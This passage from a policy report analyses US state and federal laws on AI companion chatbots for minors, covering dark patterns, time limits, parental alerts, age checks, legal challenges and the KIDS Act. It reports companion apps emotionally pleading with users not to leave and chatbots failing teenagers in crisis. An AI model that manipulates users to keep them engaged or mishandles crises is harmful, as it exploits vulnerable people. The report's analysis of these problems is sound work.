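*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the companion apps Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. One researcher followed a fixed script on each app, from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription, and others marked the recordings. They counted 276 dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. When told that the researcher was about to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the companions expressed sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi's reply began "Wait, please don't go!"

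From January 2027, Washington's law will require operators to take reasonable measures against such pleas when the user is a minor. State laws will be harder to apply to other features that Rauh and colleagues recorded, because those features are part of the app rather than the conversation. Replika, Linky and Paradot reward users for opening the app each day. Idaho bans giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals. That ban might cover Linky's random card draws but probably not a fixed daily reward. Linky and Paradot also give users virtual currency for turning on notifications. Character.AI's account-deletion page, which the Canadian team recorded, warned departing users that they would lose "the love we shared". A law about chatbot outputs may not cover that message, because the company wrote it.

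The walk-through shows only what a new user saw at one point in time, and one plea from Nomi doesn't establish how often Nomi pleads. But the walk-through predates nearly all the laws, so repeating it in 2027 could show whether the apps have changed.

### Time limits

Evidence on time limits is indirect. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 people in which people who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. The participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led them to chat more.

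California's default limit of two hours a day would at least reach the heaviest users. The founder of OpenCharacter, a small companion platform, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that its average user spent about 30 minutes a day there, while the top 1% spent three to four hours. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, mentions reports of teenagers using it for up to seven hours a day.

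Shorter sessions might also make other safeguards work better, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its protections can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. But the companion apps in the Singapore test did their harm within 20 messages, which a teenager can exchange in well under an hour, so a time limit can't replace a crisis protocol.

How the session ends may also matter. Knox and colleagues describe users who feel guilty about leaving a companion alone, and an abrupt cut-off at one hour could worsen that guilt. They suggest that a happier ending for the character might help, and mention Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, some of which grew up and left home instead of dying.

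### Alerts to parents

An alert helps only if a parent has linked an account, the system detects the danger and the parent responds well. The London study suggests that the system will often miss the danger when a child never states the problem outright.

Detectors can also flag users who are not in danger. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the same share applied to a million teenagers, 1,500 of them would be in danger. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce 1,350 correct alerts and about 9,985 false ones, so only about one alert in eight would be correct. A company could have staff check each alert before acting on it, but then strangers would read the private messages of thousands of children who are not in danger.

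Alerts may also make children less willing to confide in a chatbot. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues cite, people who believed an interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves. A teenager who knows that the chatbot may alert her mother could stop mentioning suicide to it. For a child whose parent is the danger, an alert could increase that danger. SB 1119 allows for this by letting the operator connect the child to a crisis line instead.

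### Age checks

Most of the stricter duties protect only users whom the operator identifies as minors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that many companion platforms only ask users to tick a box to confirm their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes how easily young people could join Character.AI with a false age. A 15-year-old who did so in 2026 could have used the same characters that failed the Singapore test.

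Software that estimates age from a photograph has improved quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these programs and counts a false positive when a program places someone under an age limit at or above it. In one test, Challenge 25, programs judge whether a person appears to be at least 25, which leaves a margin above a legal limit such as 18. In the first round, in 2024, false-positive rates on one set of photographs ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, Biometric Update reported. By May 2026 the best program had a false-positive rate of 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

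Many adults between 18 and 24 will fail a check set at 25 and need another way to prove their age. Without that margin, errors are common. In the 2024 round, the programs' average error in the test for ages 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years, so a 16-year-old could easily pass for 18. SB 1119 also has different memory settings for users under 16 and those aged 16 or 17, and face scans with errors this large could not reliably tell the two groups apart.

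OpenAI announced ChatGPT's age prediction in January in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system doesn't require a photograph at first, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that it soon placed some adults in the teenage version. To leave that version, they may have to give an outside company an identity document or a video selfie.

Even an accurate system for estimating users' ages would mistake many adults for minors, because adults outnumber minors. If a service had nine million adult users and one million minors, and its system classified 95% of each group correctly, it would put 950,000 minors and 450,000 adults in the protected version and miss 50,000 minors. Adults would make up almost a third of the users in the protected version, and they could leave it only by handing over more personal data.

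How much that matters depends on who receives the data. One developer, Noé Campo, showed The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he could read every conversation on his app, Seewa AI, even though it promised users that "All conversations are encrypted". Few people would want to give such an app their passport. California avoids this by having the phone or app store send an age signal, but the signal relies on parents to enter the right age.

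### Do strict rules send teenagers elsewhere?

After Character.AI closed its chats to minors, teenagers pleaded on Reddit for alternatives, and small developers went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley launched an app called HereHaven in January 2026 and told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". He said his core users were 16 to 25. OpenCharacter's founder said that users arrived from Character.AI communities almost immediately and that the platform now has 100,000 users. It let users connect AI models without safety training, and he found what they wrote "quite disturbing". The reporters also found a character on one of these platforms seeking a "perfect suicide partner".

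This is good evidence that some young people moved to worse products, but nobody has counted them. The developers' figures cover all their users, and none of the developers reliably knows its users' ages. The move also followed a company's own decision, not a state law.

Earlier bans on other platforms suggest that only some users move to a replacement. In 2015 Reddit closed two forums devoted to abuse. Some members left the site, and those who stayed used far less hate speech, according to research summarised in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026). When two later communities rebuilt themselves on their own websites, participation fell, but some of the remaining activity grew more extreme. If companion users behave the same way, a ban would reduce the number of teenagers talking to companions, but the most determined ones would end up somewhere more dangerous.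 *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* also cautions that people who mention a rival platform haven't necessarily moved to it. The same caution applies to teenagers who ask for alternatives.

Whether a rule helps overall depends on how much it improves the regulated product and how many users it drives away. Let *h₀* be the share of conversations that go badly before the rule, *h₁* the share afterwards, *h₂* the share on the alternative apps, and *d* the share of users who move there. If everyone keeps chatting as much as before, the rule does more good than harm as long as:

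*d* < (*h₀* − *h₁*) / (*h₂* − *h₁*)

Suppose 80% of crisis conversations on a companion app go badly, compared with 95% on the alternatives users would switch to. A rule that cut the app's rate to 50% would still help overall as long as fewer than two thirds of users left. If the rule cut the rate only to 75%, it would do net harm once more than a quarter left.

The rules also differ in how many people they are likely to drive away. A ban or a one-hour limit gives a teenager an immediate reason to leave an app, but a better crisis protocol doesn't, because she won't notice it until she needs it. Requiring better crisis responses is therefore safer than imposing bans or time limits, which would also need to reach the apps that teenagers turn to next.

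As written, the state laws often cover those apps, even one that a man runs from his flat in Paris, but an attorney general may never hear of such an app. Some users are also learning to build their own chatbots, so there may be no company to regulate. Switching apps isn't always harmful, however. Judging by the Singapore results, a teenager who leaves Character.AI for ChatGPT has probably moved to something safer.

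### How to tell whether the laws caused an improvement

The most useful test would repeat the same scripted conversations from several states before and after the laws take effect. Several of the laws start on January 1, 2027, so researchers have until the end of December 2026 to record how chatbots behave without them. They have until July 2027 for Idaho's law and most of SB 1119.

Researchers would need ordinary accounts on the public apps, some registered to 14-year-olds and some to adults, on phones physically in each state. Repeating the London study unchanged would not work because it used the developer interface, which bypasses any protections a company adds for users of a certain age or state. The test scripts should include explicit crises, signs of crisis scattered through a conversation, requests for praise and attempts to say goodbye.

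Suppose an app's rate of safe responses to a suicidal teenager rises from 40% in December to 70% in February in Washington, and from 40% to 55% in Texas, which has no companion-chatbot law. The difference-in-differences method used in the breach-law studies would subtract Texas's 15-point rise from Washington's 30-point rise, leaving 15 points as the estimated effect of the law. The test needs many conversations to detect an effect of that size. With *n* conversations per state in each period and rates near 50%, the estimate's margin of error is about 196/√*n* percentage points. That is about 20 points with a hundred conversations, which is too wide to detect the effect in this example, and about six with a thousand.

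As with the breach laws, a nationwide improvement would hide the effect of a state's law. If Texas also rises to 70%, the estimated effect is zero, even if Washington's law was the reason for the change. This is the most serious problem because many of the companies' changes so far have been nationwide. Comparing the US with other countries helps only a little, since companies often change their products worldwide.

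Researchers could also run the scripts every week to see whether the chatbots' behaviour changes abruptly when a law takes effect, though companies may well adjust months early. If responses to self-harm improve but responses to signs of psychosis don't, the crisis duties are more likely to be the cause. A duty that protects only minors should change responses to the 14-year-old's account more than responses to the adult's. None of these comparisons would be conclusive, because a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide would push a company toward the same changes.

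Chatbots also improve or get worse when a company replaces the underlying model. Peart and colleagues cite a test of responses to suicide risk that users revealed indirectly. The share of responses that referred to the risk was 5.6% for GPT-4o mini, 8.3% for GPT-4o and 41.7% for GPT-5. All three models came out before the first companion-chatbot law took effect. Researchers who simply compared 2026 with 2027 could easily mistake this kind of progress for an effect of the laws. They can't always tell when a model has changed, because companion apps often update their models without publishing version numbers.

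Scripted tests hold the user constant, but real-world figures also depend on who uses each app. If the most vulnerable teenagers leave a regulated app for HereHaven, the regulated app's record will improve even though nobody is safer. The tests should therefore cover small apps too, even obscure ones.

### What reports, audits and surveys could add

From July 2027, operators must report their crisis referrals to California, which will publish the reports. Unlike simulations, these reports will cover real users. But the number of referrals can rise because of better detection or because of more false alarms. In the example of the million teenagers, halving the false alarms would cut referrals from about 11,300 to 6,300, even though the system would catch just as many children in danger. A reader could mistake that drop for a decline in care.

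The reports would be far more useful with a count of users and an independent check of a sample of conversations. They also can't provide a comparison with the period before SB 243, because the first reports are due 18 months after the law took effect.

SB 1119's audits could supply some of the missing detail, because auditors can examine how a company's systems work and how often they fail. But the first audits are not due until 2029, and by then auditors will find it hard to reconstruct what the chatbots did before the laws took effect.

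Measuring harm itself would require surveys of young people in many states. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) shows how researchers can measure attachment. Participants rated statements each week, including one about feeling sad that their conversations with the AI were over. At the end, the researchers told them the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Asking teenagers similar questions in Washington and Texas, before and after January 2027, would show whether the laws had reduced dependence in addition to changing what the chatbots say.

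## Could courts or Congress displace the state laws?

Courts could strike down a state chatbot law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress could pass a new statute that overrides state chatbot laws. As of early December 2026, neither had displaced a companion-chatbot law. No company appears to have challenged one in court, though technology companies have sued over state laws on social media warnings, children's accounts and AI-generated nude images. Those cases and a few older ones give a fair idea of which chatbot rules courts might strike down.

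### Does the First Amendment protect a chatbot's replies?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech by individuals and companies, and it also protects people's right to receive speech. If a chatbot's replies count as speech, a state needs a good reason to restrict them, and sometimes an exceptionally good one. If they don't, the state can regulate a chatbot much as it regulates other products, such as car brakes.

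The best-known ruling on whether the First Amendment protects chatbots' replies came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI. The company argued that it does and asked a federal trial court in Florida to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. She wrote that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they are. She also let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, as long as the claim concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in the chats.

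The ruling gives the states only limited help, because Judge Conway left the question open, a trial judge's decision binds no other court, and the settlement in January 2026 ended the case before any appeal. She also accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive the replies. That argument doesn't depend on a machine having rights. If a state banned a chatbot from answering an adult's questions about abortion or gun control, it would be restricting what that adult can read, whatever produced the answer.

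Companies can also argue that their staff shape what a chatbot says. OpenAI's staff, for example, write rules on how its models should talk to minors, which is somewhat like an editor's judgement. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform may be expressing itself when it chooses which posts to display. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the result, questioned whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the choice to an AI system. Courts will probably treat most chatbot replies as speech, at least when an adult has asked for them.

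Whether a state law survives a First Amendment challenge depends on the test a court applies. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), a legal briefing for members of Congress, sets out the main tests. A law that targets speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny. The state must then show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. If a law doesn't restrict speech at all, the state needs only a conceivable rational basis for it, which nearly every law has.

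### Notices and warnings

Forcing a company to say something can violate the First Amendment too. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to give only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own product. Such a requirement must be reasonably related to a sufficient government interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

The suits over social media warnings are largely about how far that exception extends. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that states are making platforms deliver the government's opinion. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), the group's announcement of its November suit, calls the New York messages "state-scripted". Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has blocked a similar law in Colorado. *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026)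 describes the October suit against California's version, AB 56, and Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group* covers a parallel case in Minnesota.

A platform can plausibly object to a warning label that says social media harms young people's mental health, because researchers still argue about how much it does. The "not human" notices are among the parts of the chatbot laws least vulnerable to legal challenge, even if NetChoice wins all of its warning-label cases, because nobody disputes that a chatbot is a machine. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, is a little more vulnerable because it also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which is closer to an opinion.

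A company could make the narrower objection that Washington's hourly schedule repeats the notice more often than is justified. It could cite the two experiments in which labels hardly changed what adults believed or did. A court would probably still uphold the schedule, because a notice costs almost nothing and children may be easier to confuse than adults.

### Limits on what a chatbot may say

New York's ban on unsafe features is the most vulnerable of the state laws. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California had argued that games were different because the player takes part in the violence. The Court replied that minors have First Amendment rights and that interactive stories are nothing new. It applied strict scrutiny and rejected the state's research, which showed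 a correlation between violent games and aggression but not that the games directly caused it.

A chatbot company would make the same argument about New York's ban on giving minors personal opinions. The ban singles out a kind of content, and it applies even when a 17-year-old asks what the chatbot thinks of her essay. The best experiments on flattery studied adults, and the best tests of crisis replies used simulated users. A judge might well find that evidence too indirect under strict scrutiny. Studies of real teenagers would therefore help in court as well as in the legislature.

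New York has better arguments for other items on its list. A chatbot that tells a child it is a real person makes a false statement about the product, and states have long been able to punish companies for deceiving customers. The 12-hour limit on using personal disclosures restricts how the product handles data, so a court might not treat it as a speech rule at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have found that some limits on platforms' design features don't restrict speech. The same reasoning could help California defend its default settings for notifications and session length. NetChoice's challenge to a Virginia law that limits children under 16 to an hour a day on each social media app by default raises a very similar issue.

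Courts might strike down even the rules against encouraging suicide. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of William Melchert-Dinkel, who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. It held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide but not merely for encouraging or advising one. His victims were adults, and courts give states more room to protect children. A law is also more likely to survive if it requires operators to take reasonable measures against replies that encourage suicide, as most do, than if it punishes each reply.

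### Age checks and risk assessments

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law that makes pornography websites check visitors' ages. The Court had struck down earlier attempts to keep such material from children online, but this time it applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so an age check burdens adults only incidentally.

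That reasoning applies well to sexual chatbots but poorly to those that help with homework. The Texas law applies to sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, while most of what ChatGPT writes is lawful for a child to read. Some courts have applied strict scrutiny to age limits that don't concern pornography and struck them down.

The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reached the opposite result in June 2026. It ruled for Ohio in a dispute over its law requiring a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens a social media account. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, attack the decision as the product of a moral panic and connect it to *Paxton*. They are probably right that age checks are spreading beyond pornography. No state in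 the Sixth Circuit has a companion-chatbot law, so the decision can persuade the courts most likely to hear challenges to such laws but doesn't bind them.

NetChoice filed new lawsuits in November that could settle the point in New York. They challenge the state's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts social media feeds for minors, and a Vermont law, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026). The chatbot law's age rule resembles the one in the SAFE for Kids Act because both give a restricted product to adults who won't prove their age. If NetChoice wins the SAFE for Kids case on that ground, the chatbot law's age rule would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

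California's SB 1119 is open to a different challenge because it requires written assessments of risks to children. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Hawaii among other states, blocked part of a California children's privacy law that required online businesses to report on the risk that children would see harmful material. The court held that this requirement forced companies to express opinions about speech. California can answer that a chatbot operator is assessing its own product, while the older law made websites judge what other people had posted.

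The table estimates how exposed each kind of duty is.

| Duty | Closest precedent | Risk that a court blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Lenient test for factual disclosures | Low |
| Ban on posing as a human | Consumer-deception law | Low |
| Measures against sexual content for minors | *Paxton* | Low |
| Default time limits, memory and notification settings | Mixed rulings on social media design | Moderate |
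| Written risk assessments | The Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling | Moderate |
| Restricted version for adults who refuse an age check | *Paxton*; the Ohio decision | Moderate to high |
| Ban on flattery or personal opinions | *Brown* | High |

A company would also struggle to get a whole statute struck down at once. *Moody* requires anyone challenging a law in all its applications to show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Judges can usually strike one provision and leave the others in force. So litigation is more likely to remove parts of some laws in some regions than to eliminate the state laws altogether, and the rules would then vary by court as well as by state.

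### Section 230 and interstate commerce

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. Without it, Facebook could be sued over every defamatory comment on its site. Section 230 also overrides state laws that are inconsistent with it.

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided. A chatbot's operator supplies the model that writes the replies, so it is hard to call them someone else's. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. A company could still argue that users' prompts shape the replies and that, on Character.AI, users wrote many of the characters' descriptions. The second argument might protect the company from liability for the descriptions, but a court is unlikely to extend that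 protection to months of conversation that the model wrote. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230, when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed.

Companies could also invoke the Constitution's commerce clause, which courts read as limiting state laws that burden trade between states. Their best argument would be that a chatbot is one national product, so New York's rules in effect govern a teenager in Ohio. The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even if the pigs were raised in other states. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and produce almost none of it, so nearly all the cost of new pens fell on farmers elsewhere. The Court still upheld the dismissal of the farmers' lawsuit. It held that a state may regulate what companies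 sell within its borders as long as it doesn't favour its own businesses.

The justices disagreed about how to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, so a challenge remains possible where the burden is extreme and the benefit slight. The chatbot laws look less vulnerable to such a challenge than the pork rule. They treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike and apply only to users in the state. An operator can also switch on most of the required features by location, whereas a farmer can't tell which piglets will end up in California. A company that can run separate versions cheaply has a weaker claim that one state is regulating the whole country.

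### Why nobody seems to have sued

The two chatbot laws in force since the winter of 2025–26 require little more than notices and a crisis protocol, so companies did not have much reason to fight them. A company would also look bad defending a right to let its chatbot flatter children. A trade group such as NetChoice can take that criticism in its members' place, which is part of its purpose. Companies have more reason to fight the laws that take effect on January 1, 2027.

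Delay can hurt a company's chance of getting a state law blocked. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* follows xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces realistic nude images of people. The law carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, nearly three months after the law was signed and five days before it took effect. The judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had delayed and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

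A company that wants to stop Washington's or Oregon's chatbot law before January has already waited more than half a year since the legislature passed it. A December suit against New York's law would still look prompt, because Governor Hochul signed it only nine weeks before it takes effect. New York's law also contains the provisions most likely to fail in court.

### What the White House can do without Congress

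In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told officials to list burdensome state laws, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides a state rule that makes an AI system alter truthful output.

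The order doesn't cancel any state law. A president can enforce federal statutes and ask courts to apply the Constitution, but only valid federal law can override a state's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order. EPIC is right that a president can't erase state laws on his own. The task force would have to use the same constitutional arguments as the companies, and it does not appear to have used them against a companion-chatbot law.

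The order's exemption for child-safety laws is narrower than people often say. It applies to the national law that White House advisers are told to draft for Congress, which should leave state child-safety protections alone. The instructions to the task force contain no such limit. The exemption in the legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 is narrower still. It would leave states free to apply their general laws to protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. SB 1119 is written specifically for chatbots and isn't a general law, so a bill drafted from the framework could override it even if the bill's sponsors truthfully said that states could still protect children.

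White House officials have also pressed state legislators directly, including in Republican states. In February 2026 they told Utah's legislators that they opposed a bill by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and called it "unfixable". The bill, which did not pass, would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. Officials also pressed legislators over a bill in Tennessee. So including child protection in a broader AI bill has not been enough to prevent White House opposition. Even so, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

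### The KIDS Act and its chatbot rules

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, has gone further in Congress than any other bill with rules for chatbots. The House passed it on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, and the bill got 11 more votes than it needed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), in the text prepared for the vote, includes a four-page title on chatbots. The title covers almost any AI system sold to consumers that converses in ordinary language, which plainly includes general assistants. Companies take on duties when they know, or should have known, that a user is under 17, whereas most state laws also protect 17-year-olds.

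For those users, the chatbot may not claim to be a licensed professional. The company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI system at the start of a user's first interaction and whenever the user asks. If the user brings up suicide, the company must show how to contact a crisis line. It must also have reasonable policies to make the chatbot suggest a break after three hours of continuous use, and policies to address sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, alcohol and tobacco.

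These rules are weaker than most of the state laws. A regular user might never see the AI notice after the first day. The crisis duty doesn't mention self-harm short of suicide, and the chatbot title contains nothing on flattery, romance, emotional dependence or chatbots pleading with users not to leave.

Under Section 407, the chatbot title would override a state law only to the extent that the two conflict, and states could give minors greater protection, an arrangement known as floor preemption. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts usually find a conflict when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

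Every companion-chatbot law would apparently pass that test. An operator can show Washington's hourly notice and still suggest a break at three hours. California's default limit would end the session before the federal duty arose. Where a state requires less, as Idaho does by accepting a permanent label instead of timed notices, the operator would follow the state law and add the federal break message. New York's reminders for adults would also remain in force, because nothing in the title conflicts with them. The bill expressly preserves state tort and product liability law, so families could keep bringing suits like Garcia's.

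Companies could still dispute what "greater protection" means. One might claim that New York's memory limit gives children less protection because it can hide distress that builds up over several days. That claim would probably fail, since the federal crisis duty begins with what the user says in the conversation and an operator can meet it without any memory.

The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the act, and state attorneys general could sue under it after notifying the commission. This would matter most in states such as Texas and Florida, whose attorneys general could enforce a chatbot rule without their legislatures having to pass one.

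The act also orders the National Institutes of Health to run a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. The agency must report within four years of the act becoming law, which leaves no time to set up the study or analyse the results. Still, a study that followed the same children for several years could answer questions that scripted tests can't.

### One break reminder under a floor and a ceiling

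Suppose three 16-year-olds, in California, Washington and Texas, each chat with a companion chatbot from 6 to 10 p.m. one day in October 2027. All three have used the chatbot before, the company knows their ages, and no parent has changed the settings. The last column of the table shows what would apply if Congress kept the KIDS Act's rules but barred states from adding their own notices, breaks or time limits.

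| | State law only | KIDS Act as a floor | Same rules as a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Session ends at 7; two hours a day at most | No change | Break message at 9; she can chat until 10 |
| Washington | AI notice at 6, 7, 8 and 9 | Same notices, plus a break message at 9 | Break message at 9 |
| Texas | Nothing | Break message at 9 | Break message at 9 |

The Texan gains one message whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling, but a ceiling takes protections away from the other two.

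Even she may gain little. The federal duty applies to a "continuous and uninterrupted interaction", and the bill doesn't specify whether a break for dinner restarts the three-hour count. According to OpenAI's figures, the average teenager on ChatGPT stops long before three hours, so the message would reach only a few very heavy users. Those users need it most, but nobody has shown that it would make them stop.

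For any given federal rule, then, a floor protects users at least as well as a ceiling does, if companies respond in the same way to both. A ceiling can be better for users only if it comes with a stronger rule than Congress would otherwise pass. This isn't far-fetched, because companies might accept a demanding national law in return for being free of the state ones. Let *s* be the share of minors in strict states, *a* the protection they get there, *b* the protection that a federal floor gives everyone else, and *c* the protection under a ceiling. The trade helps minors overall if:

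*c* > *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If 35% of minors live in strict states whose laws give them 10 points of protection, and a weak federal floor gives the rest 2, the average is 4.8. A federal ceiling, which would override the stricter state laws, would have to give every minor more than that to do more good in total. A law about half as protective as the strict states' laws would pass this test, though minors in those states would lose protection. The KIDS Act's chatbot rules would fall well short of it. The threshold rises as more states pass strict laws, and would be 6.8 if strict states held 60% of minors. It would rise further if a company applied a strict state's rule nationwide, because children elsewhere would already have some of that protection.

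### The other bills, and the bargaining over them

The Senate has not taken up the House bill. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified a competing Senate measure as the main obstacle. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The package includes the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require social media platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. The House version of that act would require only reasonable policies, and several senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

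The Senate package would require "family accounts" for chatbots, through which parents would manage a child's use (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Civil liberties groups dislike that approach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that it would force one model of parenting on every family (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). The objection is strongest for a teenager who uses a chatbot to ask about something she can't safely discuss at home.

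Two other Senate bills deal with chatbots alone. The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify every user's age. Chatbots would have to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human, twice as often as Washington State requires. It is the strictest federal proposal and the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it would keep minors from lawful conversation and make every adult prove their age. The SAFE KIDS Act, from Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff, would set up a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

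General AI bills could unintentionally affect the chatbot laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend some state AI laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these as laws "related to AI development". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

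Washington's hourly notice does not concern development, since an operator can add it to a finished product. But California's assessment before release arguably does, and New York's flattery ban might too if a company had to retrain its model to comply. A three-year suspension starting in early 2027 would also have outlasted the deadline for California's first audits. Trahan has since revised the bill. As of December 4, none of the three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI would override stronger state laws, according to the newsletter Transformer.

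The White House offered Congress a more direct exchange in June. It would support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from AI copies of their voice or face, if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Much of the offer was aimed at Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who leads on the Kids Online Safety Act and co-sponsors NO FAKES. In mid-2025 Blackburn had negotiated a compromise on a ban on state AI laws, but she withdrew her support after deciding that its exceptions for children's safety were too weak. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

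That history explains why a deal is hard to reach. Legislators who care about children's safety can already get state laws without giving anything up, so a federal offer has to be better than what the states are passing.

### After the November elections

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Democrats feared Republicans would rush through an AI bill before then. Congress has little time left to pass the KIDS Act and other pending bills, which lapse in early January. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

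Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that new bills will have to survive a veto and hopes that this will lead to light regulation. The need to survive a veto could just as easily lead to no federal regulation, since Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

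Congress is more likely to pass a law on children's chatbots than on AI in general, because both parties have voted for such rules and the president has said that he wants children protected. A law like the KIDS Act, setting a minimum standard that states could exceed, could pass in 2027. A law that overrode California's would need the support of Democratic leaders, many of whom are from states whose laws would be weakened. California's Democrats helped to stop a federal privacy bill in 2022 because it would have weakened their state's law.

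### The case for one national rule

The strongest argument for a national law is that Congress could protect children in every state at once. Thirty-five states have no chatbot law, and their legislatures may take years to pass one, if they ever do. A child in Texas or Florida is no less at risk in the meantime than one in California. However, a federal law that set minimum standards and let states go further would meet this need as well as one that barred stricter state laws.

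Anyone arguing for a federal ceiling on state laws has to show that strict state laws do harm. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, argues that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance and "fail to meaningfully protect children from harm". The compliance complaint is familiar, and the burden is heaviest for small companies. The claim about children deserves more attention, because obeying every state's rules at once could make a chatbot less safe. Congress could at least consider the rules together and drop those that work against each other.

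There is also a democratic argument for displacing the state laws. If New York's ban on flattery leads a company to retrain its main model, people in Ohio get the new model without having voted for the legislators who passed the ban. They might be better off, but a state with worse judgement could change everyone's chatbot in the same way. If companies instead split their products by state, they have to track users' locations, which reduces those users' privacy.

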